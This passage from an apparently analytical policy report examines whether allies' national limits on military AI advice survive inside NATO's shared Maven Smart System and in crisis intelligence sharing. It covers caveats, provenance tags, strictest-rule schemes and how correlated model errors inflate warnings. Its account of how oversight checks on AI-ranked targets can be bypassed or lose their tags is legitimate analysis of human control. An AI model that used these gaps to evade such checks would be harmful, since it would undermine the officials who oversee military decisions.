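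That was non-enforcement, and there is no way to tell how common it was. A caveat that officers quietly ignored would still count as tight in the table. The ratings also leave out special forces, which some governments may have used because they were free of the usual restrictions. France, for example, had a small special forces unit fighting in the south while its main contingent stayed in Kabul. According to *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018), scholars do not share a definition of a caveat, which makes findings hard to compare. The Afghan record is therefore strong evidence that governments seldom repeal caveats to please allies, but much weaker evidence that soldiers obeyed them.

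### Cluster munitions and Article 21

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and many fail to explode until someone picks them up or steps on them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its parties from using, making, storing or transferring them, and from helping anyone else to do so. Most NATO members accepted this limit, but the United States, their strongest ally, never joined the convention.

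Canada, Britain, France and other NATO members wanted to be free to operate with American forces, as the Canadian Pugwash Group explains in *Canada continuing to fail on cleaning up cluster munitions law*. The negotiators therefore added Article 21 to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It obliges parties to encourage other states to join and to discourage them from using cluster munitions, but it allows parties to take part in military operations with states that might use them. A party still may not use or store the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munitions.

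Allies disagree about how much help this allows. Wareham (2024), in *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, gave the strict reading for the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigns for the ban. On that reading, a party's officers may join an operation but may not help plan a cluster attack, transport the shells or agree to rules of engagement that allow their use. Germany ordered its soldiers not to use, request or transport the weapons, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

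Canada took a much looser view. Its law allows a Canadian officer in command of a multinational force to direct the use of cluster munitions by countries outside the convention. Turcotte (2023), a critic of the law, says no other country has made such exceptions. CTV News reported in *Canada ratifies cluster bomb treaty after years of controversy* that the government defended the law as necessary for working with the United States. In a parliamentary hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, a Canadian official argued that the provisions on joint operations probably explained why so many countries had joined the convention.

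If the official was right, the ban would not have been adopted without the gap. Washington did not take part in the negotiations, but it lobbied its allies on the question while they were under way. Allied pressure can therefore shape a limit while it is still being written. The gap did not erode an existing limit, because there was no earlier, stricter rule. But a government that writes its first rules on AI advice with American preferences in mind could leave similar gaps.

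The core of the ban has held. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) found no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party since 2008, although someone used them in Mali, a party, in May 2026. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million of the weapons. The parties kept to the ban even as the United States became more hostile to it. In December 2025 the United States and Russia cast the only votes against the yearly United Nations resolution supporting the convention, the first time the United States had voted against it.

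### American shells in Germany

The ban on helping others has worked less well. Since July 2023 the United States has sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. A year later the German broadcaster ARD reported that some had come from an American depot at Miesau, in western Germany, and had crossed Germany and Poland. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that the US Army had confirmed storing such shells at Miesau. German law forbids anyone to move cluster munitions into, out of or through the country, and Germany's foreign minister had publicly opposed sending them to Ukraine.

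German ministers told ARD that they could not confirm the shells were there and knew nothing about any transit. But an American spokesperson said the German armed forces receive documents listing the contents of shipments from Miesau. If that is correct, someone in the German government had the information and either did not pass it on or did not act on it.

The form of erosion depends on whether German law applied to the shipments. If it did, officials failed to enforce it. If the agreement on American forces in Germany puts their stocks outside German jurisdiction, as Human Rights Watch thinks, this was bypass, because German soldiers observed the ban while a partner did what it forbids, on German soil and for a war effort that Germany supports. The gap may have existed from the start. In a leaked American cable of 2 December 2008, the day before Germany signed the convention, a German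 official assured the Americans that they could keep storing and transporting cluster munitions in Germany.

The United States did withdraw its cluster munitions from bases in two other host countries, Norway and Britain, in 2010. So a stronger partner does sometimes adjust to its allies' limits, at least when it can keep the weapons somewhere else.

A similar case may arise in Bulgaria, which is also a party. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, one of them Bulgarian. If Bulgaria lets the company take part, its government will have to explain why this is not a forbidden transfer.

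### Leaving the treaties

Lithuania is the only state that has left the cluster munitions convention. Its parliament approved the exit in July 2024 by 103 votes to 1, with four abstentions, and the exit took effect in March 2025. Laurynas Kasčiūnas, then defence minister, cited Russia as the reason. In Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*, he argued that such conventions matter "when all countries adhere to them".

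Five NATO members then left the Ottawa Convention, the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026. Poland's exit became official in February (Counter-IED Report, *Lithuania’s departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition creates dangers*). All five border Russia, and their governments said they needed mines to defend themselves against it.

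Fear of Russia explains these exits better than allied pressure does. The five dropped the bans for all uses, including the purely national defence of their own borders. If they had wanted to fit in with American forces, they could have asked for wider exceptions for joint operations. Ukraine, which is outside the alliance but under attack, also moved in 2025 to suspend its duties under the mine treaty. Any pressure from allies was mostly against leaving. Norway's foreign minister called Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention regrettable in a statement published in Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania withdraws from Convention on Cluster Munitions*. In September 2024, other parties to the convention had urged Lithuania to reconsider, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

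Allies may still have influenced the timing. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty in March 2025, and each country may have found it easier to leave alongside the others. This looks a little like the sequence in the erosion argument, in which small states catch up with a powerful and permissive partner, but these countries were neighbours facing the same enemy. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, so fear alone does not explain why a country leaves.

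Some supporters of repeal argue that the alliance needs it. The Ukrinform opinion article *NATO's Collective Defense vs. the Cluster Munitions Convention* claims that the convention hampers NATO's ability to defend its members and calls for a single policy. If Russia attacked a member, allies inside and outside the convention would have to defend it together under different rules. Governments that accept this argument would be loosening their limits because of both the threat from Russia and the needs of the alliance, but their public statements might mention only Russia.

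### Bases in the 2026 war with Iran

A state can also limit a partner by refusing it the use of its bases. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, Spain refused to let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for the strikes. Donald Trump responded by threatening to cut off trade with Spain. Britain also withheld its bases at first, but within days it let the United States use them for what it called limited, defensive strikes on Iranian missile sites.

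Spain kept its limit. Britain quickly loosened its own, but the government cited Iran's attacks on other countries in the region as the reason, so American pressure was at most one of the causes. These were public decisions by heads of government about a single war, so they are weak evidence of how a standing rule would hold up. Trump's threat shows that a refusal can bring retaliation outside defence, but a threat made in the first days of a war is poor evidence of lasting harm.

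To hold the Americans to defensive strikes, Britain had to know what each mission from its bases was going to attack. Under the law that Goddard describes, lending a base can count as assistance if the host knows what the partner is doing. Britain could ask for a target list, but it would have had much more trouble enforcing a condition that no AI system had helped to choose the targets.

### Why advice is harder to limit than weapons

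A state can keep an inventory of its weapons, but no one can keep one for advice. Germany reported in 2016 that it had kept 570 cluster munitions for training, and the number has since fallen to 50. Suppose, by contrast, that an allied analyst asks a language model to summarise forty intercepts and pastes two of its sentences into a report. A colonel uses the report to rank three possible targets, and the ranking goes on a slide. If a red-card holder asks whether AI chose the first target, the colonel may honestly answer no, even though the ranking drew on a report that included the model's text.

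German ministers said they knew nothing about the shells at Miesau, even though the shells were heavy, dangerous and listed in shipping documents. A country trying to enforce a limit on AI advice would have far less evidence to work with.

Caveats and red cards also take effect late, after advice has already had much of its influence on which options a staff considers. A red-card holder can refuse to strike the target at the top of the list, but can't object to a target omitted by the model, because nobody in the room knows that target exists.

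Article 21's limit on requests would also be easy to get around if it were applied to AI. Someone has to choose a shell, and an officer who asks for cluster munitions by name has plainly broken the rule. But if a state forbids its staff to let AI rank targets, one of its officers could still ask an allied headquarters to pick the ten most important targets out of six hundred within five minutes. The officer would not have mentioned AI, but no human staff could do the job in that time. A rule to prevent this would need to cover requests that a partner can meet only by using a method the officer's own state forbids.

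Domestic politics may protect limits on AI advice less well than it protected caveats in Afghanistan. German governments kept their caveats partly because members of parliament had to approve each deployment and worried about casualties. Voters notice when soldiers die or bombs hit civilians, but they are unlikely to hear that a planning staff skipped a check on a model's summary. A party in a coalition government has little reason to bargain over a rule its voters have never heard of. Limits on advice may therefore be easier to drop quietly, as Housen dropped the limit on where Belgian troops could go.

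Advice is easier to control than cluster munitions in one respect: a state can check advice after it arrives, but no inspection before firing can make a cluster munition acceptable. The state can therefore write its limit to cover what its own officials do with an assessment instead of how a partner produced it. The two-analyst rule would then apply to any warning on which ministers are asked to act, whether it was written by a model, a person or both. The state would not need to find out whether AI was involved, and a partner could not help it bypass the rule by leaving out an AI label.

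The drawback is the amount of work. Suppose a ministry receives 200 assessments from allies each day, 20 of them written with AI help, and each check takes two analysts 15 minutes. Checking those 20 would take 10 hours of analysts' time a day, while checking all 200 would take 100 hours, or 13 people working eight-hour shifts. The ministry could reduce this by checking only the assessments that call for military action, perhaps five a day, and accepting the risk that a bad summary gets through elsewhere.

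The older tools would still help if allies adapted them. A coalition's matrix could have rows for summarising reports, ranking targets and drafting plans. For each task, it could show whether each ally's forces may act on AI output and what check must come first. A commander could then see which contingents may take on each task. A strict ally would keep its limit, though it might lose influence, as Germany did in Afghanistan.

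Red-card holders would need to see how a target got on the list as well as the imagery of it. Allies could test this in an exercise by mixing targets that people had chosen with targets that a model had ranked. They would give the red-card holders the usual files and ask them to refuse the model-ranked targets. If the officers could not tell the two apart, a state could not enforce a caveat against acting on AI-ranked targets and would have to require its own check on every target.

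## Whose limits apply inside a shared command system

Whether an officer can tell that an AI model ranked a target depends largely on the software that delivered it. In NATO's operational headquarters, that software is now MSS NATO. Officers from all 32 members can use it, including those whose governments restrict what they may do with AI advice.

### What NATO bought and how it spread

NATO's technology agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase of Maven from Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO set out what it needed. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) calls this one of the fastest procurements in the alliance's history. According to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025), the allies agreed to buy the system without competing bids, and nine member states were already using it. NATO did not disclose the price, as Breaking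 Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* noted.

NATO bought the software for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's missions and standing headquarters. The software's AI tools include language models. NCIA says the software is for targeting, planning, combining intelligence, following events on the battlefield and speeding up decisions. The same product therefore supports both the analysts who assess a threat and the planners who respond to it.

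Headquarters staff first used MSS NATO in an exercise in May 2025. That August, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO's largest exercises from Norway, hosted training on the system for more than 100 people. By March 2026, the software was running at SHAPE, NATO's top military headquarters in Belgium, and at the joint command in Brunssum in the Netherlands. The joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, was about to get it. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, as saying that NATO was still at "the foothills of understanding" what the system could do.

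The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). In July it had more than 10,000 users. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported on 30 November that everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it, that all 32 member states had access, and that NATO expected to extend it to the rest of its organisation.

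### The path of one recommendation

Suppose a NATO headquarters is defending a member's border, and one ally supplies drone images and artillery. That ally forbids its gunners to fire on an AI-suggested target until two of its own analysts have checked the target. NATO has published little about how its version of Maven handles such a case. Much of the detail below comes from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which describes the American version. NATO's version may lack some of the functions described there.

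The ally starts by uploading its own images of vehicles in a wood. It can withhold images or attach conditions to them. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of Task Force Maven, which runs the system for NATO, says that if a state marks an image "not for targeting", a tag in the image's data can keep it out of the targeting tools altogether. The ally also knows whether its own staff used AI on the images, but it knows less about its partners' data. CSIS describes software from other companies feeding its own AI detections into Maven, so a partner's model may already have labelled a blurred shape as a missile launcher.

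The software then fuses the data into one map. In 2024 one American command's version drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around anything they classify as a target, and analysts are supposed to confirm or reject the label. A national limit is hard to apply because all users work from the same underlying data. The ally's officers can see that a model drew the box, but it isn't publicly known whether NATO's map still shows that the label came from a model after someone has confirmed it.

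Next, a model proposes options. The American version can rank the available weapons for a strike and lets users compare them by time, distance and fuel. Language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs Task Force Maven, describes such AI in Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed* as a "Digital Staff Officer" that offers a commander several options and predicts their effects. Suppose the ranking tool puts the cautious ally's artillery first because those guns are closest. The ally could forbid its officers to open the tool, and NATO could perhaps enforce this through their user accounts. An officer who saw the ranking would know that software had produced it, though perhaps not which model.

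When a multinational staff chooses an option, an officer from the cautious ally can ask for a check, but the other officers can pick from the AI's ranking without one. The ally may also have nobody on the team. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps used the Maven AI system and about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In a NATO cell of 20, at least 12 of the 32 allies would have no officer present. Their governments would not know that AI had contributed unless someone told them or they could read the system's records.

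The ally's limit does not bind the commander who orders the strike, so the ally has to rely on a caveat or a red-card holder. A commander who works in MSS NATO probably knows that software ranked the options, but no public NATO rule requires the order to say so.

Finally, the ally's gunners receive the order. They are under their own state's full command, so the limit applies in full and the two analysts can delay the shot. But the gunners have to know that AI suggested the target. David told Defence iQ that NATO is building an audit trail showing where each piece of information came from and which application processed it. The gunners' national headquarters can apply the limit immediately if it can read that trail, but if it receives only coordinates and a time, it has to ask whether AI was involved or check every order.

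The ally therefore has the most control over its own data and its own guns, but AI is mostly used in the steps between them. Even the ally's control over its data may be incomplete. Suppose the ally tags its images "not for targeting", but a language model uses them to write that twelve vehicles are hidden in the wood. The tag keeps the images out of the targeting tools, but it keeps that sentence out only if the software copies the tag to everything a model writes from the images.

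### Who controls permissions, updates and tests

Originator control also applies to intelligence in MSS NATO. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that the NATO staff responsible for the data build each supplying state's restrictions into the system. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the system also complies with NATO's labelling standards. David said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) that the software controls who can see what based on each user's identity. The public accounts of these controls concern data, and none describes a setting that hides AI rankings from officers whose governments forbid their use, or names the official who decides which tools an officer may open.

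NATO controls all software revisions and updates, according to David, and runs the system on its own servers. The system can work with many models and already supports some from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. NATO plans to add more. The public record does not show which official or committee approves a new model, or whether member states have a vote.

Before the system had its full security approval, David told Defence iQ that the approval would let NATO add new connections without repeating the process each time. Updates could then come quickly, which would make it harder for a state that tests software before use to keep up. NATO's 2021 principles allow for checks by individual states as well as by NATO, so such a state would have grounds to ask for a copy of each new model in advance.

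Staff officers also build their own applications on the platform. They had built about 50 by mid-2026, and David expected hundreds of officers to be building more by the end of the year. A new application can put the same model to a different use. An officer could take a model that NATO had tested on summarising reports and use it to rank bridges to destroy. A state that reviewed only new models would miss that change.

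NATO's Data and AI Review Board is supposed to help put the six principles into practice, but NATO has not publicly reported that the board ever assessed MSS NATO. SHAPE's announcement of full capability credited the Security Accreditation Board, which cleared the system for NATO's classified network, and did not mention the Review Board. NATO may have kept an assessment internal. But Lubecke calls MSS NATO the largest provider of AI in the alliance, so if the Review Board has not assessed it, the principles have had little practical effect where they matter most.

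David thinks NATO and Europe tend to "over-engineer policies" and regulate technology too heavily. The task force tests connections between systems before the allies have signed a standard for them. It hopes widespread use of Maven will create a "de facto standard". This could bring the interoperability gains NATO has sought for decades, but it could also lead national staffs to build their procedures around Maven before their governments have decided what limits they want.

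No ally is publicly known to have attached conditions to the use of AI advice in MSS NATO. Governments with doubts about Palantir have mostly acted through their own purchasing decisions. In April 2026 the German military's head of cyber defence said he did not see the military awarding Palantir contracts at the moment, according to Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and France tried out its own command system, Arcadia, at a NATO exercise in June.

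Poland made the opposite choice, signing a five-year, $300 million contract for its own Maven system in November 2026. Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026) lists logistics, cyber defence, training, reconnaissance and command among the system's uses. According to Faisal's *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal* (2026), Poland will keep control of the data, encryption keys and servers. These terms protect Polish information, but they do not require anyone to check what the software recommends. NATO's purchase may have encouraged Poland's, but the Polish military had been cooperating formally with Palantir since December 2024, three months before NATO signed.

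### Letting the strictest rule govern

To handle clashes between national rules, Oktenli proposes that each ally declare what it permits, in machine-readable form, before they share a system. The system applies the strictest declaration by default and logs which one it applied at the moment of action. The allies also rehearse disagreements in exercises. Oktenli designed this for autonomous weapons, but allies could adapt it to advice by declaring the check they require before anyone acts. The cautious ally would declare that two analysts must approve any AI-ranked target. MSS NATO would then withhold every AI-ranked target from the commander until two analysts had approved it, regardless of which ally was going to fire.

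Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* details a similar scheme, also for autonomous weapons. Each state lists the levels of authority it recognises and what each level permits. Software compares the lists to find the highest level that every participant accepts, and recalculates when a state joins, leaves or changes its rules. In the article's example, the United States, Japan, India and Australia assemble a naval patrol at short notice. They register their lists in the days before it sails, and the patrol operates under the strictest of the four.

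Software can rank levels of autonomy because they run from less to more, but checks on advice are harder to rank. Suppose one ally requires two analysts to approve a target, another requires a lawyer, and a third bans language models but accepts image recognition. None of these rules is the strictest. To satisfy all three, the coalition would have to require two analysts and a lawyer and ban language models, which would be stricter than any of the allies wanted.

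Some allies also have no written rule on AI advice that they could declare. If the software treated a missing declaration as permission, a state that had been careful in practice but had written nothing down would have no influence over the tool's limits. Treating it as a refusal would prevent the coalition from using the tool at all. In Geopolitical Monitor's scheme, an ambiguous declaration reduces what the whole coalition may do. That rule would be hard to sustain in an alliance of 32 where several large members have published almost nothing on the subject.

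NATO already lets a state that supplies data restrict how everyone uses it. If an ally marks its image "not for targeting", no officer of any nationality can use that image in the targeting tools. But when a model on NATO's servers produces a ranking from a dozen states' data, no single state supplied the ranking, so no state has the same right to restrict its use.

### Secrecy, delay and exclusion

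Governments may refuse to declare their rules because an enemy could exploit them. In Global Security Review, Oktenli warns that allied systems that visibly follow different rules when they respond give adversaries "a map of where the alliance hesitates". An enemy that learned one ally's gunners always waited for two analysts could move its launchers before the analysts finished. Allies could keep the declarations on a classified network, although Oktenli proposes publishing them. Secrecy may protect less than governments hope, since an enemy can work out some of the rules by provoking the allies and watching how they respond.

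The logs create a similar problem, because states treat records of their military decisions as secret. Geopolitical Monitor proposes that each state keep its own log and share only a hash of each entry, a short code that software computes from the text. The hash does not reveal the entry, but it no longer matches if someone later alters the text, so partners could detect tampering. They still could not tell whether the analysts had looked at the target or signed off without looking.

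A strict rule for everyone could also slow the whole coalition. Suppose ten enemy missile launchers appear, a model identifies them all, and every ally has guns in range. Ally A fires without a check. B's check takes 5 minutes, C's takes 20 and D's takes 60, and the checks run at the same time. The table shows whose guns could fire before the launchers moved.

| Launchers | Time until they move | If the strictest rule binds everyone | If each rule binds only its own forces |
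|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes | Nobody's | A's and B's |
| 4 | 30 minutes | Nobody's | A's, B's and C's |
| 3 | 2 hours | Everyone's | Everyone's |

D's rule would let seven of the ten launchers escape, though it might also catch a mistaken target.

Geopolitical Monitor proposes reducing the delay by setting different limits for different tasks. One state's approval could be enough to intercept an incoming missile. An attack on a type of target the allies had approved in advance could need a majority, and other attacks could need unanimity. No vote could authorise anything above the level every participant had accepted, but the other allies could still outvote D on a particular strike within that level. More exceptions would let the allies act faster but would weaken the protection D gets from its own rule.

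An enemy could also exploit the scheme by jamming one ally's radio link to slow the whole coalition. If a participant drops out of contact, the software reduces what the coalition may do until that participant gives fresh approval. Geopolitical Monitor accepts this because it considers it unsafe to assume consent during a communications gap. For advice, the allies could instead keep applying the missing state's last declared rule, which is unlikely to have changed within the hour.

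Exclusion is the most serious problem for cautious allies. An ordinary caveat slows only the forces of the state that issued it, so its partners gain little by leaving that state out, but under the strictest-rule scheme they gain a lot. Without D, the common delay falls from 60 minutes to 20, and the remaining allies can hit seven launchers instead of three. Leaving out C as well cuts the delay to 5 minutes and puts all ten within reach. C and D could stay in the group by loosening their rules, and their partners would have a stronger reason to ask them to than they have today, so a scheme meant to protect strict limits could erode them faster.

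The partners may not be able to leave D out if they need its airfields or artillery. D could also use NATO's consensus rule and approve a mission only if its limit applied throughout. If the system logged each time partners excluded D, D's parliament would at least have evidence of the limit's disadvantages. A small ally with few forces would have little to bargain with except its vote in the Council, which it would have to use before the operation began.

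### Applying each limit only to a state's own forces

The simplest alternative is to let each state's limits bind only its own staff and forces. *Boundary Crossing*, a proposal for coalition drones, describes software in which each drone carries its own state's rules in machine-readable form and follows them, while the partners share the same picture of the situation and can trace every action. In the launcher example, only D's guns would wait an hour. D would lose the urgent tasks, but its partners could act faster without excluding it from the group.

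National rules often take this form already. The German defence ministry (BMVg) has a framework for AI that applies to its own area of responsibility and does not regulate allies. Like a caveat, such a limit needs no agreement from anyone else.

It is less clear whether the limit should follow an officer into a NATO headquarters. Suppose D bans the use of AI to rank targets and posts a major to SHAPE. If the ban applies there, the major cannot use one of the office's main tools, and partners may prefer to fill the post with someone who can. If it does not apply, D's officers can do in Belgium what D forbids at home, and D's gunners may later act on the results, which would bypass the ban even if nobody intended it.

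*Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, from the US Air Force's Air University, raises a related question about weapons that researchers have not settled: what legally defines the "nationality" of an autonomous system? The question also applies to a ranking in MSS NATO, where NATO runs the software, a French or American company may have made the model, and the data comes from many states. D's rule for its "own" systems might not cover any of these unless D defines "own" to include every system its officers use.

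An ally can gain more control by running its own command software. Particle.news' *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir’s Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption* reports that the German general Kai Rohrschneider said members can choose other software as long as it connects to NATO's. D's system could hold each incoming order until two analysts had signed it. But like red-card holders, D's analysts could only reject the target. They would not see what the model had left out unless NATO sent that too.

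The allies could also combine the two approaches, using the log from Oktenli's scheme but leaving enforcement to each state. Every ranking would carry a tag recording which model produced it and who had checked it, and the tag would stay attached when the ranking became an order. D's software would hold an unchecked target, while A's would let it through. No ally would have to reveal its rules or wait for another's check. D would have no say over its partners' strikes, but it could enforce its own limit without checking every order. NATO's "not for targeting" tag suggests the technology is largely available.

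Tags work only while the information stays in the system. David told Forces News that NATO's senior commanders support Maven but that many officers of David's rank would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". If one of them retypes a ranked list of targets onto a slide, the tag is lost. The tag would also have to be specific. In a headquarters where software handles nearly every report, a tag reading only "AI" would soon be on almost all of them, and D's analysts would go back to checking every order.

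## Whether limits survive when intelligence is shared in a crisis

Tags in MSS NATO help only while a ranking stays in the software. In a crisis, governments share much of what they know as finished intelligence, which is a report that one country's analysts write for another country's decision-makers. They usually don't share the images and intercepts behind it. A state can therefore easily bypass its own limit by relying on a partner's AI-written report.

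### How a model's score becomes an ally's warning

Suppose an ally's model analyzes satellite images of a border region and gives a 62% score to the possibility that a group of vehicles is preparing to attack. An analyst who agrees writes that the vehicles are "probably" preparing. The ally's intelligence service changes this to "we assess" in the version for partners, and an official in the cautious state's capital shortens it to "ally expects attack". That line doesn't show that a model was involved, which images it used, how old they were or what score it gave. This can happen without anyone lying, and while the cautious state keeps the limit on its own models.

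The same thing can happen at NATO, which gets most of its intelligence from its members. Secretary General Mark Rutte met the heads of civilian and military intelligence from all 32 allies on 18 November 2026, according to NATO (2026). Between such meetings, headquarters staff combine national reports into assessments for the North Atlantic Council. They would rewrite an AI-written warning once more before the allies consulted on it under Article 4.

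A cautious government could use the consensus rule to delay a decision until its analysts had finished. But if the Council set a four-hour silence deadline, the government's ambassador would have to object within that time. The ambassador would be asking 31 allies to wait, while an attack might be on its way, because nobody could say whether a model had written the warning. Most governments would probably let the decision pass. Their two-analyst rule would still apply at home, but it would have had no effect on the alliance's response to a possible attack.

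Doubting an ally's warning can also be a mistake. From late 2021, American officials told allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. French intelligence doubted this because it thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, admitted to *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. France had formed its own judgment, as the two-analyst rule is meant to ensure, but that judgment was wrong. A check is useful only if the people doing it have evidence that lets them tell a good warning from a bad one.

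### What Lynch and Vandier say NATO lacks

Major General Paul Lynch, the senior NATO intelligence official who wants common standards for AI, gave an example of the problem at a conference in Colorado in May 2026. Two allies each train a model on their own images, with their own labels and priorities, then send the same NATO commander reports that contradict each other. Breaking Defense quotes Lynch asking which report the commander should use, "on what basis, with what confidence?"

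NATO has no agreed answer on whether national limits on military AI survive when allies share intelligence in a crisis. Lynch wants standards for how allies train and document models, how they attribute AI-made products, and how much confidence a given use requires. Some members already process satellite images with AI, while others are only starting to consider basic questions about it. Even without AI, NATO takes in commercial satellite data mostly through exceptions and workarounds, and it still needs rules on how to use and classify the data and who may receive it.

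Accounts of Lynch's remedy differ. Wentling (2026), in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, writes that Lynch called for one common AI model and interface for NATO's commercial and national partners. Breaking Defense quotes Lynch as calling, in the same speech, for "common AI model documentation" and common interfaces, which would let each ally keep its own model as long as all allies described their models in the same way. The quotation is better evidence than Wentling's paraphrase. It also fits NATO's revised AI strategy, in which NATO aims for growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance and so assumes that there will be several.

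Documentation matters because allies can set their models to issue warnings at different thresholds. Finabel's *One more challenge to EU unity?* notes that designers often build military decision support around fixed rules, and that allies' interoperability frameworks cover data and connections but overlook whether the systems decide in the same way. One ally's software might flag a build-up when it sees three of five warning signs, while another's might wait for four. The word "flagged" would then mean something different from each ally, even if the connection between them worked.

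Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, said outdated policies limit the allies' capacity to share classified information and so hinder NATO's use of AI. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making NATO look disorganised, and it credits the remark to another publication, Rapporteur. The report is therefore a lead to check and only weak evidence of what Vandier said.

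The complaint would fit Vandier's current work. On 25 November, the day before Sputnik's report, he presented the 32 allies with a plan for a "combat cloud" due to be operational in 2027, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026). Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, has made a similar complaint on the record. He said that allies have enough sensors to track many air threats but keep the data in systems that cannot share it in real time, according to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025). Goffus wants a common layer of data across countries and classifications, and said that the obstacle is not technical. NATO's 2025 Data Strategy also promotes a coordinated approach to handling data, according to Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025).

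Looser security rules could help national limits by letting the two analysts see an ally's images and the model's records, which would make the check more useful. But if the rules only let allies share finished reports faster, they could harm those limits, because ministers would get more AI-written advice and have less time to question it.

### When two warnings are really one

Ministers are more likely to believe a warning that comes from two allies. Whether they should depends on how the allies reached it.

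Suppose that 1% of the build-ups near a border are preparations for an attack, and that a model flags 90% of those preparations and 5% of the harmless build-ups. Out of 10,000 build-ups, the model flags 90 of the 100 attack preparations and 495 of the 9,900 harmless build-ups. Of its 585 flags, 90 are correct, so a flag raises the estimated chance that a build-up is preparation for an attack from 1% to about 15%.

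Suppose a second ally has an equally good model whose errors are independent of the first one's. It flags 81 of the 90 real cases and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so when both models flag a build-up, the chance of an attack is about 77%. If the second ally instead runs the same model on the same data, ministers would still see two allies agree, but the second model would repeat every flag, right or wrong, and the chance would stay at 15%.

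| What ministers receive | Real preparations | Harmless build-ups | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two flags, unrelated errors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two flags, half the false alarms shared | 86 | 248 | 26% |
| Two flags, same model and data | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| One flag, while an unrelated model sees nothing | 9 | 470 | 2% |

The third row assumes that the second model repeats half of the first model's false alarms and 95% of its correct flags. Even this partial overlap removes most of the benefit of a second opinion. Allies with different models could easily have this much overlap if they bought the same commercial satellite image or if their models were trained on similar pictures.

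Intelligence services made this mistake long before they had language models. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented them to the United Nations as established fact. Nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. An American presidential commission found in 2005 that his claims had circulated in almost 100 reports, and that German intelligence had largely kept American officers from questioning him directly.

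If ministers already put the chance of an attack at 10%, perhaps because troops had been gathering for weeks, one flag would raise it to 67% and two unrelated flags to 97%. A government could then reasonably act on one flag. But the model's flag may be based on the same troop movements, in which case the ministers would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

The same calculation can be used to estimate how much the two-analyst rule helps. Suppose the analysts examine the original images, accept 90% of the real warnings and let through one in five false alarms. They would pass 81 real warnings and 99 false ones, so a warning they passed would have a 45% chance of being right, up from about 15%. If they had only the ally's text, they would have no good way to tell the 90 real warnings from the 495 false ones, and the chance would stay near 15% even if they signed.

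### What this means for a common model

The contradictory answers in Lynch's example are useful to the commander, and a single model for all of NATO would eliminate them. When one of two unrelated models flags a build-up and the other doesn't, the chance of an attack falls to about 2%, which gives the commander a good reason to look again before moving any forces. If NATO used only the model that flagged the build-up, the commander would see the warning but not the disagreement.

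One model could still be the better choice if it were much more accurate. Suppose a joint effort produced a model that caught 95% of real preparations and raised a false alarm in only 1% of harmless cases. One flag from it would mean a 49% chance of attack, compared with 15% for the original model and 77% when two unrelated models agree. To match 77%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%. However, waiting for two models to agree would confirm only 81 of the 100 real preparations, while one of the original models alone would catch 90.

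A common model would also help an enemy. If Russian forces learned which decoys the model misidentified as missile launchers, or which camouflage it failed to detect, they could fool 32 governments at once. If the allies used several models, Russian forces would need a trick that worked on all of them, or some allies would notice.

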